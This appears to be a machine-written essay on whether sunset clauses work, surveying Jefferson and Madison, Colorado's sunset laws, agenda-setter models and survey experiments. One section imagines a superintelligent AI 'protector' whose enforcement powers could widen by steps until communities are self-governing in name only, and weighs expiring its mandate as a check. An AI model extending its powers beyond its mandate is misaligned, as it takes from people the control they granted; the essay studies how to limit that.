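# Do Sunset Clauses Work? The evidence on expiring powers, and its use for a superintelligent protector's mandate

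## What a sunset clause is, and what would count as success

A sunset clause is a provision that ends a law, a public body or a power on a set date unless someone renews it. Legislatures have attached such clauses to tax cuts, surveillance powers, business regulations and small licensing boards. According to the UK Parliament's glossary entry *Sunset clause*, legislators usually include one so that they can reconsider a law's merits after a fixed period. Supporters expect the clauses to end powers that no longer serve their purpose, while sceptics expect legislators to keep renewing powers without examining them closely.

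### The terms, in one example

Suppose a state legislature sets up a board to license hearing-aid dealers and writes into the statute that the board ends on 1 July 2030. That provision is a sunset clause. A decision to keep the board past that date, with or without changes, is a reauthorization. The fall-back is the legal position on 2 July 2030 if the legislature has made no decision, and it depends on how the statute is written. If the licensing requirement ends along with the board, anyone may sell hearing aids. If the board ends but the requirement stays in force, no newcomer can lawfully enter the trade, because nobody can issue a licence.

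In *Temporary Legislation*, a study of expiring American statutes, Gersen (2007) argues that temporary laws differ from permanent ones only in that they end if legislators do nothing. He thinks this difference matters enormously because it takes a great deal of effort to get anything through a legislature.

Most modern schemes pair the expiry date with a review. *The Sunset Process*, by the Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services, describes Colorado's current rules, which would apply to the hearing-aid board as follows. A state research office evaluates the board and reports by 15 October 2029. Legislative lawyers turn its recommendations into a draft bill, which can cover only one agency. A committee holds a public hearing, where the research office must show a public need for the board if it favors renewal. The legislature can then pass a bill extending the board for up to 15 years.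 If no bill passes, the board has one more year to wind up its affairs, and it refunds part of the fee on any licence that would have outlasted it. The process generally excludes the main departments of state government and basic functions such as tax collection.

A review clause is a weaker device. It requires a law or power to be examined on a schedule, but the law or power continues even if no one acts. With a review clause, a report on the hearing-aid board would be due in 2030, and the board would continue whatever the report said, or if no one wrote it. Prisk (2011), then a business minister, announced that the British government planned to use both devices for new regulations. Ministers would have to publish a review of each regulation within five years, and regulations they made under existing acts would also carry a sunset clause where the law allowed.

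British departments often miss the deadlines for these reviews. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which scrutinizes departments' assessments of their regulations, reported in 2021 that departments were finishing only 40% of reviews on time. By April 2025, 85 were overdue, over 40% of them from the Department for Transport (RPC 2025). The committee published a league table and wrote to the heads of the worst departments. The backlog fell to 47 by December 2025 and then stopped falling, according to RPC's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026), because new reviews fell overdue while departments made little headway on old ones. Most of these reviews are required by law, and the figures show how easily officials let a deadline pass when missing it has no consequences for them. The figures don't show that an expiry date would have produced better reviews, since a department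 short of time might instead rush a renewal through.

### From Jefferson to Colorado

The argument for expiry predates the term "sunset clause". In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind the next. His premise was that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it and take its fruits but may not burden it for those who follow. He argued that a man's natural claim to his land ends at his death, so he cannot by natural right oblige his successors to pay his debts out of it, and that the same is true of a whole generation.

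Generations overlap, so he needed a rule for when one gives way to another. He chose the moment when a majority of the adults alive at the time of a decision have died, and calculated it from a table of 23,994 deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon. A society with that many births a year would have 617,703 people, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that no nation could validly contract a debt for longer than that, and that every constitution and every law expires after 19 years.

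Jefferson anticipated the objection that a later generation can repeal a law it dislikes. He answered that repeal is not equivalent to expiry, because a majority rarely gets its way without obstruction. Representation is unequal, factions capture the public councils, and bribery and private interest sway their decisions. Modern sunset laws rest on this practical argument, which does not depend on his mortality tables or his theory of generations.

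James Madison argued against scheduled expiry for constitutions, public debts and ordinary laws in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of 4 February 1790. He thought a constitution that lapsed on schedule would lose the respect that comes with age, would breed factions around each revision, and might leave the country with no government if renewal failed. Some debts, such as the cost of repelling an invasion, benefit people not yet born, who can fairly help to pay. Jefferson had argued that bad laws are hard to repeal, and Madison replied that the same obstacles make good laws hard to renew. Unless legislators always acted in time, most property rights would become "absolutely defunct", and those who wanted to restore the old rights would fight those who wanted new ones. Property would also lose value as each expiry date approached. Madison preferred tacit assent, by which people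 consent to a standing law so long as they do not positively object.

Madison still thought expiry useful in particular cases. In the First Congress, Gersen recounts, Madison had won a sunset clause for the Impost Act, a revenue law, over the objection that a later Congress could always repeal it. Elbridge Gerry, who supported Madison, pointed out that without the clause the president or a single house could block repeal. Temporary laws were already common, and by the mid-1770s most colonial legislatures had committees to report on which ones to renew. The US Constitution itself limits army appropriations to two years. Alexander Hamilton defended that limit, arguing that it would force legislators to reconsider the army in public and give the opposition a regular occasion to raise the alarm.

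The modern sunset movement began with regulatory agencies. William O. Douglas, while he ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in the 1930s, proposed to President Roosevelt that every such agency should end within ten years, before the industry it regulated could capture it. Roosevelt laughed and did nothing. Four decades later the Colorado chapter of Common Cause, a citizens' lobbying group, took up the idea, and Craig Barnes, a Denver lawyer in the campaign, supplied the word "sunset". Colorado's governor signed the first state sunset law on 22 April 1976. *Sunset Laws*, a February 1977 article by Licata, reported that the law set 39 boards and commissions to expire over six years. Licata also warned that legislators might renew agencies routinely in an end-of-session rush, or that a powerful opponent might use a procedural quirk to kill an agency that deserved to live.

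Other states followed quickly. *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002), a report for the US Congress, counts 36 states with sunset laws by 1982. Twelve of these had stopped using them by 1990, for reasons that included lobbying, the cost of reviews and disappointment at how few agencies closed. In 2002 McMurtry could confirm only 18 active laws. These counts are rough. McMurtry lists Mississippi among 13 states that never had a sunset law, although its legislature was reviewing agencies under one in 1980. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) counts only three such states and places Mississippi among those that had repealed their laws.

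### Six outcomes

When the date arrives, one of six things can happen to the power.

| Outcome | Meaning | The hearing-aid board in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Retired | Legislators knowingly let the power end | They decide that dealers need no licence and let the board close |
| Narrowed | Renewal cuts the power's scope or adds binding limits | The board goes on licensing dealers but may no longer ban price advertising |
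| Renewed unchanged | The same power gets a new date | The board keeps its powers until 2045 |
| Widened | Renewal adds to the power | The board also begins to license online sellers |
| Made permanent | Renewal removes the date | The board continues with no expiry |
| Lapsed by accident | The power ends although legislators meant to keep it | The renewal bill dies in a quarrel over something else |

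Some cases are hard to classify. The US ban on certain assault weapons expired ten years after Congress passed it in 1994. It counts as retired because Congress had a bill that would have made it permanent and did not pass it. In late 2005, Congress extended the expiring parts of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law passed after the attacks of September 2001, for three months, then renewed most of them in March 2006. The first vote was a stopgap extension, a short renewal that avoids a lapse until legislators make the real decision, so the later vote determines the outcome. Legislators can also lawfully choose permanence within a sunset scheme. Colorado's advisory committees have a first expiry date, after which legislators may continue them indefinitely.

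Baugus and Bose use four categories: renewal unchanged, renewal with changes, consolidation and termination. These suit a study of state boards, but "renewal with changes" covers both a board that lost half its powers and one whose powers doubled. Consolidation can also end a body without ending its power, as in their example from Maryland. After a 2002 review found too few licensees to support a separate State Board of Electrologists, the state abolished the board and moved its work to a committee under the State Board of Nursing. A count of bodies would record a termination, even though Maryland went on regulating electrologists. The six outcomes therefore describe what happens to the power, whichever body holds it.

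Routine renewal means renewal without serious examination or change, so a board that is renewed unchanged has not necessarily been renewed routinely. Legislators may study it for a year, find it sound and leave it alone.

### Why a renewal rate proves little

The easiest outcome to count is how many powers survive. *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982), a Common Cause survey of the 35 states it counted as having sunset laws, tallied nearly 1,500 agency reviews since 1976. States terminated almost one agency in five, modified one in three, and re-created fewer than half with little or no change. Excluding one state that had re-created very large numbers of agencies unaltered raises the modified share to almost half and lowers the unchanged share to a little over a third. Stephens herself called the number of terminations the wrong measure.

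A useful body deserves renewal, so a high renewal rate may mean only that most bodies are useful. Imagine two states that each have 100 boards, ten of them worthless, and a renewal rate of 90%. One state examines every board and closes the worthless ten. The other closes ten at random, which on average removes one worthless board and nine good ones.

Real counts of terminated agencies have the same weakness. Mississippi's legislature scheduled sixteen agencies for review in 1980 and found that only one was still functioning. Closing the other fifteen would add fifteen terminations to the count but change almost nothing. In Alabama, members of the lower house voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours in 1977, less than a minute for each. Votes taken that quickly are weak evidence that an agency deserved to be kept or closed.

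Much of the effect may also come before the review. A third of the states told Common Cause that they had seen agencies "cleaning shop" ahead of time. A board that drops a bad rule in 2029 to survive its 2030 review will show up as renewed unchanged, even though the sunset date prompted it to improve. But Licata warned that the threat can also lead an agency to avoid decisions that would make enemies, or to spend its time justifying its existence. The evidence for the good kind of anticipation is weak, because it comes from questionnaires that the officials in charge of the reviews filled in for an organization that had campaigned for sunset laws since 1976.

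Baugus and Bose concede that there is "no way to know" what government would have been like without sunset laws. A legislature that closed a board at its expiry date might have closed it anyway, after a scandal or a budget cut. Researchers can partly address this by comparing states with and without sunset laws, but states choose whether to adopt them, and those that do may have differed from the rest to begin with.

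A sunset clause should therefore be judged by what its expiry date changed. The clause succeeds if bad or idle powers end or shrink sooner than they otherwise would, useful powers survive, and the gain is worth the work of reviewing. Among the states that could give Common Cause an estimate, the median review took 500 staff hours and the average cost was nearly $12,000 at the prices of the time. Ending or narrowing a power counts in the clause's favor only if the power deserved it, and widening a power may be justified. An accidental lapse counts against the clause unless the public was better off without the power.

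### A protector with a mandate

The costs of an accidental lapse grow with the importance of the power, and one hypothetical case takes this to an extreme. In it, a superintelligent AI, the protector, enforces a few minimum protections, called its floor, across many self-governing communities. The floor might forbid the torture of any mind, including minds that people create or simulate on computers, and guarantee everyone the right to leave their community. To enforce it, the protector needs implementing powers. It must inspect computers to learn whether a simulation contains someone who suffers, interpret what counts as torture, and intervene when a community refuses to stop. Each of these powers can grow by reasonable steps. A ban on torture can become a ban on severe distress, and then on ways of life that the protector judges unhappy. The right to leave can come to require an education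 that makes leaving attractive, and then inspection of the schools. Enough of this mission creep, the gradual widening of a mandate beyond its original purpose, would leave the communities self-governing in name only.

An expiry date might check the gradual widening of a protector's power, and there are proposals to put a time limit on powerful AI guardians. If the protector's whole mandate ended every 20 years, for example, it could keep a widened power only with the communities' fresh consent. But the floor of protections it enforces would end on the same date, and that may reopen the floor to negotiation. A community that wanted to keep simulated minds in torment could demand concessions for its vote or wait for the talks to fail, and the minds with most to lose might have no vote. Madison feared for property rights that rest on expiring laws. His concern applies with greater force here,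 because a lapse of even a few days could do harm that no later renewal would undo.

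## What theory predicts when inaction ends a power

A community can demand concessions for renewing the protector's mandate only if the mandate would expire without the community's vote. If the mandate were permanent, it would continue even if the community withheld its vote. Temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in what happens if the legislature does nothing, and Gersen bases his theory of temporary laws on this difference.

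What happens when nobody acts matters most when several bodies must consent to a change. It would hardly matter to a single ruler, who could repeal any permanent law she disliked and renew any expiring law she liked. Suppose that two legislative chambers and a president must all agree to any change, and that each is as likely to favor a law as to oppose it, whatever the others think. All three will want to repeal a permanent law one time in eight, so it survives seven times in eight. A law at its expiry date survives only one time in eight, because all three must want to renew it. The opinions are the same in both cases, but the expiry date moves the veto from the law's defenders to its opponents, as happens in the United Nations Security Council when a mandate comes up for renewal.

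Oregon's tax code has both permanent and expiring tax breaks. According to *Tax Code Sunsets and the Dawn of Majority Rule*, by the Oregon Center for Public Policy (OCPP), a small minority of senators or representatives can block a cut to a permanent tax break, but a simple majority can scale back one that has reached its expiry date. OCPP is an advocacy group that wants to curb wasteful tax breaks. In 2009 the legislature used a three-fifths vote to put expiry dates on every tax credit that lacked one.

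### Hamilton's argument and Gersen's additions

In Federalist 26, Alexander Hamilton defended the proposed US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding. He expected regular votes to alert the public. He also argued that an army large enough to threaten liberty could grow only by stages, so Congress and the president would have to keep up a conspiracy through successive votes to build one.

Gersen tests Hamilton's argument by comparing a permanent law that raises military spending by 10% a year with a series of one-year laws that each raise it by 10%. Both produce the same budgets, so the argument depends on a coalition finding it harder to win many votes than to win one. Gersen thinks this is plausible but far from certain. If an army was plainly against the public interest, a later Congress might repeal even a permanent law. And if temporary laws pass more easily or get less scrutiny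 at renewal, repeated votes could sustain a policy that Congress would never have made permanent.

Gersen's case for expiry dates rests largely on learning. Legislators know more when they decide a second time, so an expiry date helps most when the first decision was likely to be wrong. When the first decision was probably right, the second vote takes effort and mainly gives opponents a chance to end a good law. He therefore favors temporary laws for newly recognized risks. People tend to overestimate a danger they can easily picture, such as terrorism just after an attack, and legislators often cannot resist the demand to act. An expiry date lets them act at once and put off the long-term commitment until the fear has faded. Repeated votes may also make lobbyists more honest, since a group that misleads legislators in one round must face them again in the next.

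Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, answers that people underreact to risks as well. They dismiss evidence against what they already believe, give immediate costs more weight than later ones, and tolerate dangers they have lived with for years. She points to the decades lawmakers spent trying to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes. If a law against such a risk is already weaker than it should be, an expiry date gives its opponents another chance to remove it.

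Legislators may also ignore what they learn. Gersen reports that Congress extended a temporary tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on employers. But Congress let a tax exclusion for legal services provided by employers expire in 1992. He infers from such cases, which are only anecdotes, that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination is the norm.

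A temporary law can produce misleading evidence because people know that it will end. If Congress suspended the capital gains tax for two years, investors would rush to sell before the tax returned, so the response would be larger than a permanent cut would produce. If a temporary regulation required costly changes, firms might hold out until it lapsed, and the regulation would look less effective than a permanent one. Legislators who took these results at face value would tend to extend the first law and drop the second.

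Expiry dates also shift some of the work of deciding to a later legislature. A law's supporters must pass it and then defend it against repeal and amendment. Gersen expects a short-lived law to be easier to pass and defend, since few opponents will fight in its second year to repeal a law that ends in its third. Supporters who want to renew it face much more work in the expiry year, because passing a bill is harder than blocking a repeal. Whether the total effort is higher than for a permanent law depends on the length of the term and on how little weight legislators give to future effort.

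An expiry date also sets part of the later legislature's agenda. In a 1992 study by Christine DeGregorio that Gersen cites, expiring statutes significantly constrained the agendas of about 56% of congressional committee chairs. But the later legislature also gets an easy chance to rewrite the law. The present majority therefore risks losing its policy to its successors, while Congress keeps more control over the officials who carry the policy out. Gersen expects more expiry dates when one party controls Congress and the other the presidency, and fewer when majorities in Congress are unstable.

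Baugus and Bose apply this reasoning to state boards. Legislatures usually discipline officials through the budget, but a small board often sits inside a large department, and a threat to defund the whole department over one board isn't credible. An expiry date lets legislators threaten the board alone. That threat matters more because most state legislators serve part-time. By Baugus and Bose's count, only three states have full-time legislators who earn a full-time salary. If the theory is right, the main effect of a sunset clause will be the concessions that boards make to survive.

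The fall-back can also be an older law that few people still want. Kysar gives a hypothetical based on the US estate tax. Congress abolishes the tax for 2010 only, and the tax then returns with its old exemption for the first $1 million of an estate. Late in 2010, a majority would prefer a $3.5 million exemption first, full abolition second and the old exemption last. If the bill for a $3.5 million exemption gets stuck in procedure, the expiry date makes the majority's last choice law. Kysar concedes that permanent laws entrench old choices too.

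### Do legislators sell renewals?

Legislators may use their power to withhold renewal for their own gain. Kysar argues that an interest group that needs a renewal will offer campaign money, votes and other help to the legislators who can grant it, which gives those legislators reason to keep the group's benefit temporary. Viswanathan (2007), in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*, likewise argues that uncertainty about expiring tax provisions lets legislators extract favors from lobbyists.

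For this to work, the threat of expiry must be stronger than the threat of repeal, which legislators could use against any permanent law. Kysar has good reason to think it is, because letting a law lapse takes far less effort than repealing one. But the beneficiaries must also believe the threat. If a lapse would hurt millions of voters, and therefore legislators, the beneficiaries could reasonably expect a renewal without paying for it. The threat is most believable when a provision matters greatly to a few firms and hardly at all to anyone else.

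For legislators to gain by passing a benefit repeatedly, several short laws must also bring in more than one permanent law would. Gersen's formula for the value of a law suggests that they may not. For example, a tax break might be worth $10 million a year to an industry that values each later year at 90% of the year before. A permanent break is then worth 10/(1 − 0.9), or $100 million today, and a one-year break is worth $10 million. If the industry pays full value for a new one-year break every year, its payments also come to $100 million in today's money. Groups pay less for a law they expect to end soon, so legislators gain nothing overall by selling the break one year at a time.

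Kysar replies that real groups do not price laws this way. Limits on campaign contributions restrict what a group can give at one time, so legislators can collect more through repeated gifts. Managers under pressure to show quick profits may overvalue short-term benefits. Some groups may distrust long-term promises, because the legislator who made them can break them or lose office.

Her own figures weaken the point about contribution limits. Political action committees, which pool donors' money, could give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. In the 2008 data she analyzed, committees giving $5,000 or more accounted for only 12.28% of the average senator's donations from such committees. The limit cannot have held back most committees, though it may have held back the few with the most at stake.

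The direct evidence that legislators behave this way is anecdotal. Kysar quotes a lobbyist who liked temporary tax breaks because they guaranteed a client who would "help pay the mortgage", and a member of Congress who said that if the breaks became permanent, "I'd lose all my friends". She also cites an estimate that these recurring extensions transfer about $30 billion a year to a few special interests, but legislators may get very little of that back. When President Obama proposed making the research tax credit permanent after nearly three decades of renewals, Senate Republicans asked him to extend and improve it instead. That fits Kysar's theory, but it also fits her simpler explanation that a temporary tax break has a lower official cost.

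Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, find Kysar's case against expiry dates compelling for tax law but think she applies it too broadly. The little evidence from outside tax law supports them. Baugus and Bose began their study of state boards expecting that sunset reviews existed mainly to extract favors. They reasoned that a legislature seeking favors would put party leaders on the deciding committee and give the majority party extra seats. Of the 25 states with data, five gave the committee a stronger partisan tilt than the legislature, four involved party leaders, and only one did both.

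This test is indirect, because Baugus and Bose had no data on donations around review dates. They also point out that legislators would hardly create a licensing board just for the favors a review might bring once a decade. The favor-extraction argument is therefore fairly convincing for narrow tax breaks that expire every year or two, but much weaker for public powers that come up for renewal every ten years.

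### Take it or leave it

An expiry date can also strengthen officials who want a larger budget or wider powers. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) provides the theory. It models an official, the agenda setter, who proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If a majority rejects it, the budget goes to a fall-back that the law fixes in advance. The setter wants the largest budget that will pass. A school superintendent might want this out of a sincere belief in education.

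Consider a voter who wants schools to spend $1,000 per pupil, dislikes overspending and underspending equally, and casts the deciding vote. If rejecting the setter's proposal leaves spending at a fall-back of $800, the voter will accept any proposal up to $1,200, which is no further from $1,000. If the fall-back is $400, the voter will accept up to $1,600, and if it is zero, up to $2,000. The further the fall-back is below $1,000, the larger the budget the setter can get. If the fall-back is already $1,000, the setter can get no increase.

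Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more spending voters will approve for a new one, although the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the state of the old one. They also reach a conclusion they call seemingly perverse, that most voters may be better off if officials can raise some tax without asking them, because officials then cannot threaten them with no service at all.

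In 1976 Congress was considering a bill to make government programs seek new authorization at least every five years, with each review starting from a budget of zero. Romer and Rosenthal warned that such "sunset legislation" might make agencies stronger. Congress would want to keep many of these programs, and committees overloaded with reviews might accept whatever the agencies proposed. For important areas of spending, they thought, a fall-back budget above zero would control spending better. They offered this as a speculative extension of their model, and it applies only where the agency, or a group that wants it to grow, controls the proposal. In Colorado's sunset process, legislative lawyers draft the bill instead.

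Romer and Rosenthal also proposed a test. Oregon's school districts could raise a certain amount without a vote but needed a referendum to raise more. That amount depended on each district's spending in 1916, so it varied widely, and was often zero, for reasons unrelated to current school officials. If the model was right, districts with a low fall-back should spend more than similar districts with a high one.

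Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 Oregon districts that held budget votes in 1971. They estimated that schools could not operate on a fall-back budget below about $211 per pupil. Districts just below that threshold proposed budgets about 14% higher than districts just above it, after adjustment for income, the tax cost to each household and the number of pupils per family. The threat of closure was credible because failed votes had closed schools in some districts for several months.

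Above the threshold, the estimates ran the other way, and higher fall-backs went with somewhat larger proposals. The simple model does not predict this, although a version in which the setter cannot foresee turnout allows either direction. The Oregon evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that a fall-back no one can accept strengthens the setter, not that every cut in the fall-back raises spending.

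School officials' responses to losing a vote also suggest that the prospect of closure was a major reason budgets passed. Voters approved the first proposal in 69 of the 111 districts. In the other 42, officials resubmitted the same budget in 16 cases, a slightly larger one in three, and a smaller one in 23, though only ten of the cuts exceeded 2%. All 42 districts eventually passed a budget, 38 of them by the third vote. Ladha and colleagues found no sign that officials learned from their defeats. They suggest that, as closure came nearer, more supporters voted and some opponents changed their minds.

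Oregon later changed the fall-back. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" let a district that lost its vote spend at least as much as in the previous year, before inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this sharply limited the setter's ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fall-back. This is good evidence for the model because the rule changed while the districts stayed the same. But under the safety net, voters could no longer cut a budget by rejecting it, except through inflation.

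### Three parties and one power

A hypothetical example shows how the veto and the drafter's advantage work together. Three parties must all agree on the scope of a power, measured from 0 (no power) to 10. Narrow's ideal scope is 3, Middle's is 5 and Broad's is 8, and the power now stands at 8. Each party wants a scope as close as possible to its ideal and knows the others' ideals. One party drafts a single proposal, and each of the others accepts it unless the fall-back is closer to its own ideal.

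If the power has no expiry date, it stays at 8. Any cut would move it away from Broad's ideal, so Broad rejects it, no matter who proposes it.

Now suppose that the power expires to 0 unless all three renew it.

1. Narrow is 3 points from its ideal at 0. It accepts any scope from 0 to 6, since 6 is also 3 points away.
2. Middle is 5 points from its ideal at 0, so it accepts anything from 0 to 10.
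3. Broad is 8 points from its ideal at 0. It also accepts anything from 0 to 10.
4. All three therefore accept any scope from 0 to 6. If Narrow drafts the renewal, it proposes 3, and if Middle drafts, it proposes 5. Broad would like 8 but proposes 6, the most that Narrow will accept.

Suppose instead that the power falls back to 2, perhaps because the law keeps a basic version of it in force.

1. Narrow is only 1 point from its ideal at 2, so it accepts nothing outside the range from 2 to 4.
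2. Middle is 3 points from its ideal and accepts 2 to 8.
3. Broad is 6 points from its ideal and accepts 2 to 10.
4. All three accept only scopes from 2 to 4. Narrow proposes 3, while Middle and Broad both propose 4.

| Fall-back | Narrow drafts | Middle drafts | Broad drafts | If talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expiry | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Expires to 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Falls back to 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

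Expiry narrows the power in every case. Under total expiry, the result depends largely on who drafts and can fall anywhere between 3 and 6. Under the modest fall-back, the result is 3 or 4 whoever drafts, so the power narrows as much as under total expiry when Narrow drafts, and more when anyone else does. The modest fall-back also does less harm if the talks collapse, since a basic power survives.

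The modest fall-back can still be set too high. Below 3, raising the fall-back by one point lowers the most Broad can win by one point. A fall-back of exactly 3 produces 3, whoever drafts. If the fall-back is anywhere from 3 to 8, every change would hurt either Narrow or Broad, so the power ends up at the fall-back. Whoever writes the sunset clause must therefore guess, years ahead, the least that any party will want.

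Fear of a lapse strengthens the case against total expiry. If Narrow minds each point of shortfall twice as much as each point of excess, expiry to 0 is as bad for it as a scope of 9. Broad can then propose 8, and Narrow will accept the power unchanged. With a fall-back of 2, the same fear raises the most Narrow will accept only from 4 to 5. Total expiry is therefore the weakest check on the powers people most need.

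The example gives the drafter only one attempt. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, model a drafter who can make a series of proposals, each adapted to the policy that the last vote left in place. When policies can vary in many ways, as when legislators divide money among several groups, the drafter gets her favorite outcome whatever the original fall-back. A party with a veto, like each of the three above, can refuse every proposal and so never does worse than the fall-back, but a voter whom a majority can outvote lacks this protection. In a legislature that decides by majority, a well-chosen fall-back may therefore achieve little if one bill can cover many subjects and its drafter can keep proposing new versions. Colorado's rule that a sunset bill may cover only one agency leaves a drafter less room to do this.

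## Does an expiry date make a new power easier to pass?

A sunset clause can affect the first vote on a power as well as the vote to renew it. Gersen expects a short-lived law to be easier to pass because its opponents have less to fear from it. But its supporters also have less to gain, since the law may lapse, so the clause helps a bill only if it wins more votes from opponents than it loses from supporters.

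### What happened to 1,025 bills in Congress

Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, studied 1,025 bills from the US Congress of 2007 to 2009. According to a summary of the study in Underhill and Ayres (2022), *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, they drew the bills at random, and about 31% had a time limit. About 13% of the time-limited bills became law, compared with 5% of the permanent ones, which works out to roughly 41 and 35 bills.

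The gap does not show that expiry dates help bills to pass, because sponsors choose which bills get one. Bills that fund the government for a year, for example, are time-limited by nature and usually pass. If the sample included many of these, time-limited bills would pass more often even if the limit persuaded nobody. Selection can also hide a real effect. Sponsors may add an expiry date to save a bill that looks likely to fail, which would lower the pass rate of time-limited bills even if the date won some votes.

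Fagan and Bilgel tried to get around this problem by using the number of children each legislator had. If this number affects how readily legislators use expiry dates, and has no other connection with whether their bills pass, then any link between family size and passage must come from the expiry dates. The second condition is hard to be sure of. Legislators with more children may be older, and long-serving members may be better at getting bills through. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, a thesis that includes the study of the 1,025 bills, also found that older lawmakers prefer permanent laws on bills from certain committees. A model can adjust for age, but not for everything that goes with having a large family.

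In the model, the average effect of a sunset provision is 60%, but the effect is about 20% for bills that already include one. Underhill and Ayres take the smaller figure to be the effect of adding a second sunset provision, but Fagan and Bilgel's wording fits better with the effect on bills whose sponsors had chosen an expiry date. The figure can't be 20 percentage points, because only 13% of those bills passed. If it is a proportional increase, about 11% would have passed without the provision, and selection explains most of the gap between 13% and 5%.

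The 60% figure then depends heavily on bills that had no expiry date, and it implies that these bills would have gained the most from one. The model assumes that sponsors know how much an expiry date helps, so it is odd that they left it out of these bills, although some may care too much about permanence to use one. The thesis claims only "qualified support" for the theory that temporary laws are easier to pass.

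### Underhill and Ayres's experiment

Underhill and Ayres avoided the problem of sponsors' choices by assigning expiry dates at random. In fall 2019 they recruited 1,639 US adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had each read about one bill in Congress. The bill aimed either to reduce drug overdose deaths or to improve the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes or disabilities.

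Each bill had a liberal, a neutral and a conservative version. The liberal drug bill legalized places where people could use drugs with medical help at hand, the neutral one trained police and paramedics to respond to overdoses, and the conservative one raised the penalties for possession. The liberal Medicaid bill covered more people, including some undocumented migrants, the neutral one gave patients more information about their benefits, and the conservative one required many patients to work or volunteer.

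A third of the participants read a bill with no expiry date. Another third read that the law would expire in five years unless Congress renewed it. The rest read about a conditional sunset, under which the law would expire in five years unless the federal health department certified that it had worked. Both sunset groups also read that the present law would return if the new one expired. Participants then rated their support on a seven-point scale.

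Neither type of sunset clause produced a statistically significant change in overall support. The standard sunset lowered support by 0.003 points, and the conditional sunset raised it by 0.056. The margins of error rule out an average gain of much more than a quarter of a point. Liberals and conservatives reacted differently, however, which the averages do not show.

| Average support, from 1 to 7 | No sunset | Standard sunset | Conditional sunset |
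|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals rating conservative bills | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Conservatives rating liberal bills | 3.92 | 3.74 | 3.84 |
| Liberals rating liberal bills | 5.24 | 4.92 | 5.19 |
| Conservatives rating conservative bills | 4.48 | 4.88 | 5.08 |

Liberals' support for conservative bills rose by 0.55 points with a standard sunset and 0.63 with a conditional one, both statistically significant. Conservatives' support for liberal bills fell slightly, by amounts that could easily be due to chance. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect because sunsets made liberals more willing to support the other side's bills but did not do the same for conservatives. They warn that if legislators react the same way, wide use of sunset clauses would gradually shift the law in a conservative direction. Even with a sunset, the average liberal rating stayed below the midpoint of 4, so most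 liberals probably still disliked the bills.

Among participants whose bill had a sunset, conservatives thought it more likely than liberals did that Congress would keep the law even if it failed (3.60 against 2.93 on a seven-point scale). Underhill and Ayres offer this as one of several possible explanations for why the sunset affected the two groups differently, since people who expect a routine renewal have little reason to treat an expiry date as a concession. They also checked whether liberals responded to the sunset because they cared more about the goals of the bills, trusted science more, or lived in states run by the other party, but none of these accounted for the effect.

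The evidence that conservatives react differently is weaker than the evidence that liberals' ratings rose. Only 186 conservatives rated a liberal bill, spread over its three versions. The published averages and standard errors are consistent with a standard sunset changing conservatives' average rating by anything from a drop of about 0.95 points to a gain of 0.6, a range that includes the full gain among liberals. The difference between the two groups' reactions is about 1.5 times its standard error, below the usual threshold of about 2. Underhill and Ayres concede that their subgroups may have been too small, and they did not adjust for the number of tests they ran.

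Conservatives also rated the conservative bills higher when they had a sunset, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, though only the larger gain came close to statistical significance. Since conservatives didn't need to compromise to support these bills, the sunset's effect may come from the bills' content, as both imposed burdens on individuals, rather than from any special willingness of liberals to compromise. Underhill and Ayres suggest repeating the experiment with conservative goals such as border security.

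The participants were also members of the public, of whom 77% had a four-year degree, 52% were liberal and 34% were conservative. Legislators trade votes and have experience with earlier sunset clauses. An expiry date may be less likely to persuade them, or they may want one as an excuse for a vote they already meant to cast.

### Interrogation and phone tracking

*The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) covers a much harsher power than the ordinary health policy Underhill and Ayres tested. In three survey experiments in Israel in 2016, Motsenok and colleagues asked Jewish Israelis whether the security service should be allowed to use physical means of interrogation on Jewish citizens suspected of terrorism.

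An expiry date on its own again made little difference. In the first experiment, 60.2% approved of a new temporary policy and 55.0% of a new permanent one. Only 241 people answered about a new policy, too few to detect a gap of that size. In the second, with 402 people, approval was 53.3% for a six-month policy and 52.6% for one with no stated limit.

Offering an expiry date as a concession won over some opponents. Of the 91 people in the second experiment who refused the policy without a time limit, about 11% then accepted it for six months. Motsenok and colleagues point out that a shift of 11% of votes could decide a close question. But the 11% here is a share of those who refused, which is about ten people, or 5% of everyone who answered that version.

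When the third experiment offered 395 people the options side by side, 38.7% rejected the policy, 43.8% chose one of three temporary versions, and 17.5% chose to make it permanent. Most of the support for the temporary versions probably came from people who would otherwise have approved a permanent policy. When people in the second experiment considered the unlimited version alone, 52.6% approved it. Support for a permanent policy was about 35 points lower in the third experiment, while rejection was only about 9 points lower.

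The length people chose depended on which options were listed. When the shortest option was six months, 12.6% chose one year, compared with 32.5% when one year was the shortest option. Whoever writes the list can therefore get a longer-lasting power by leaving out the shorter terms.

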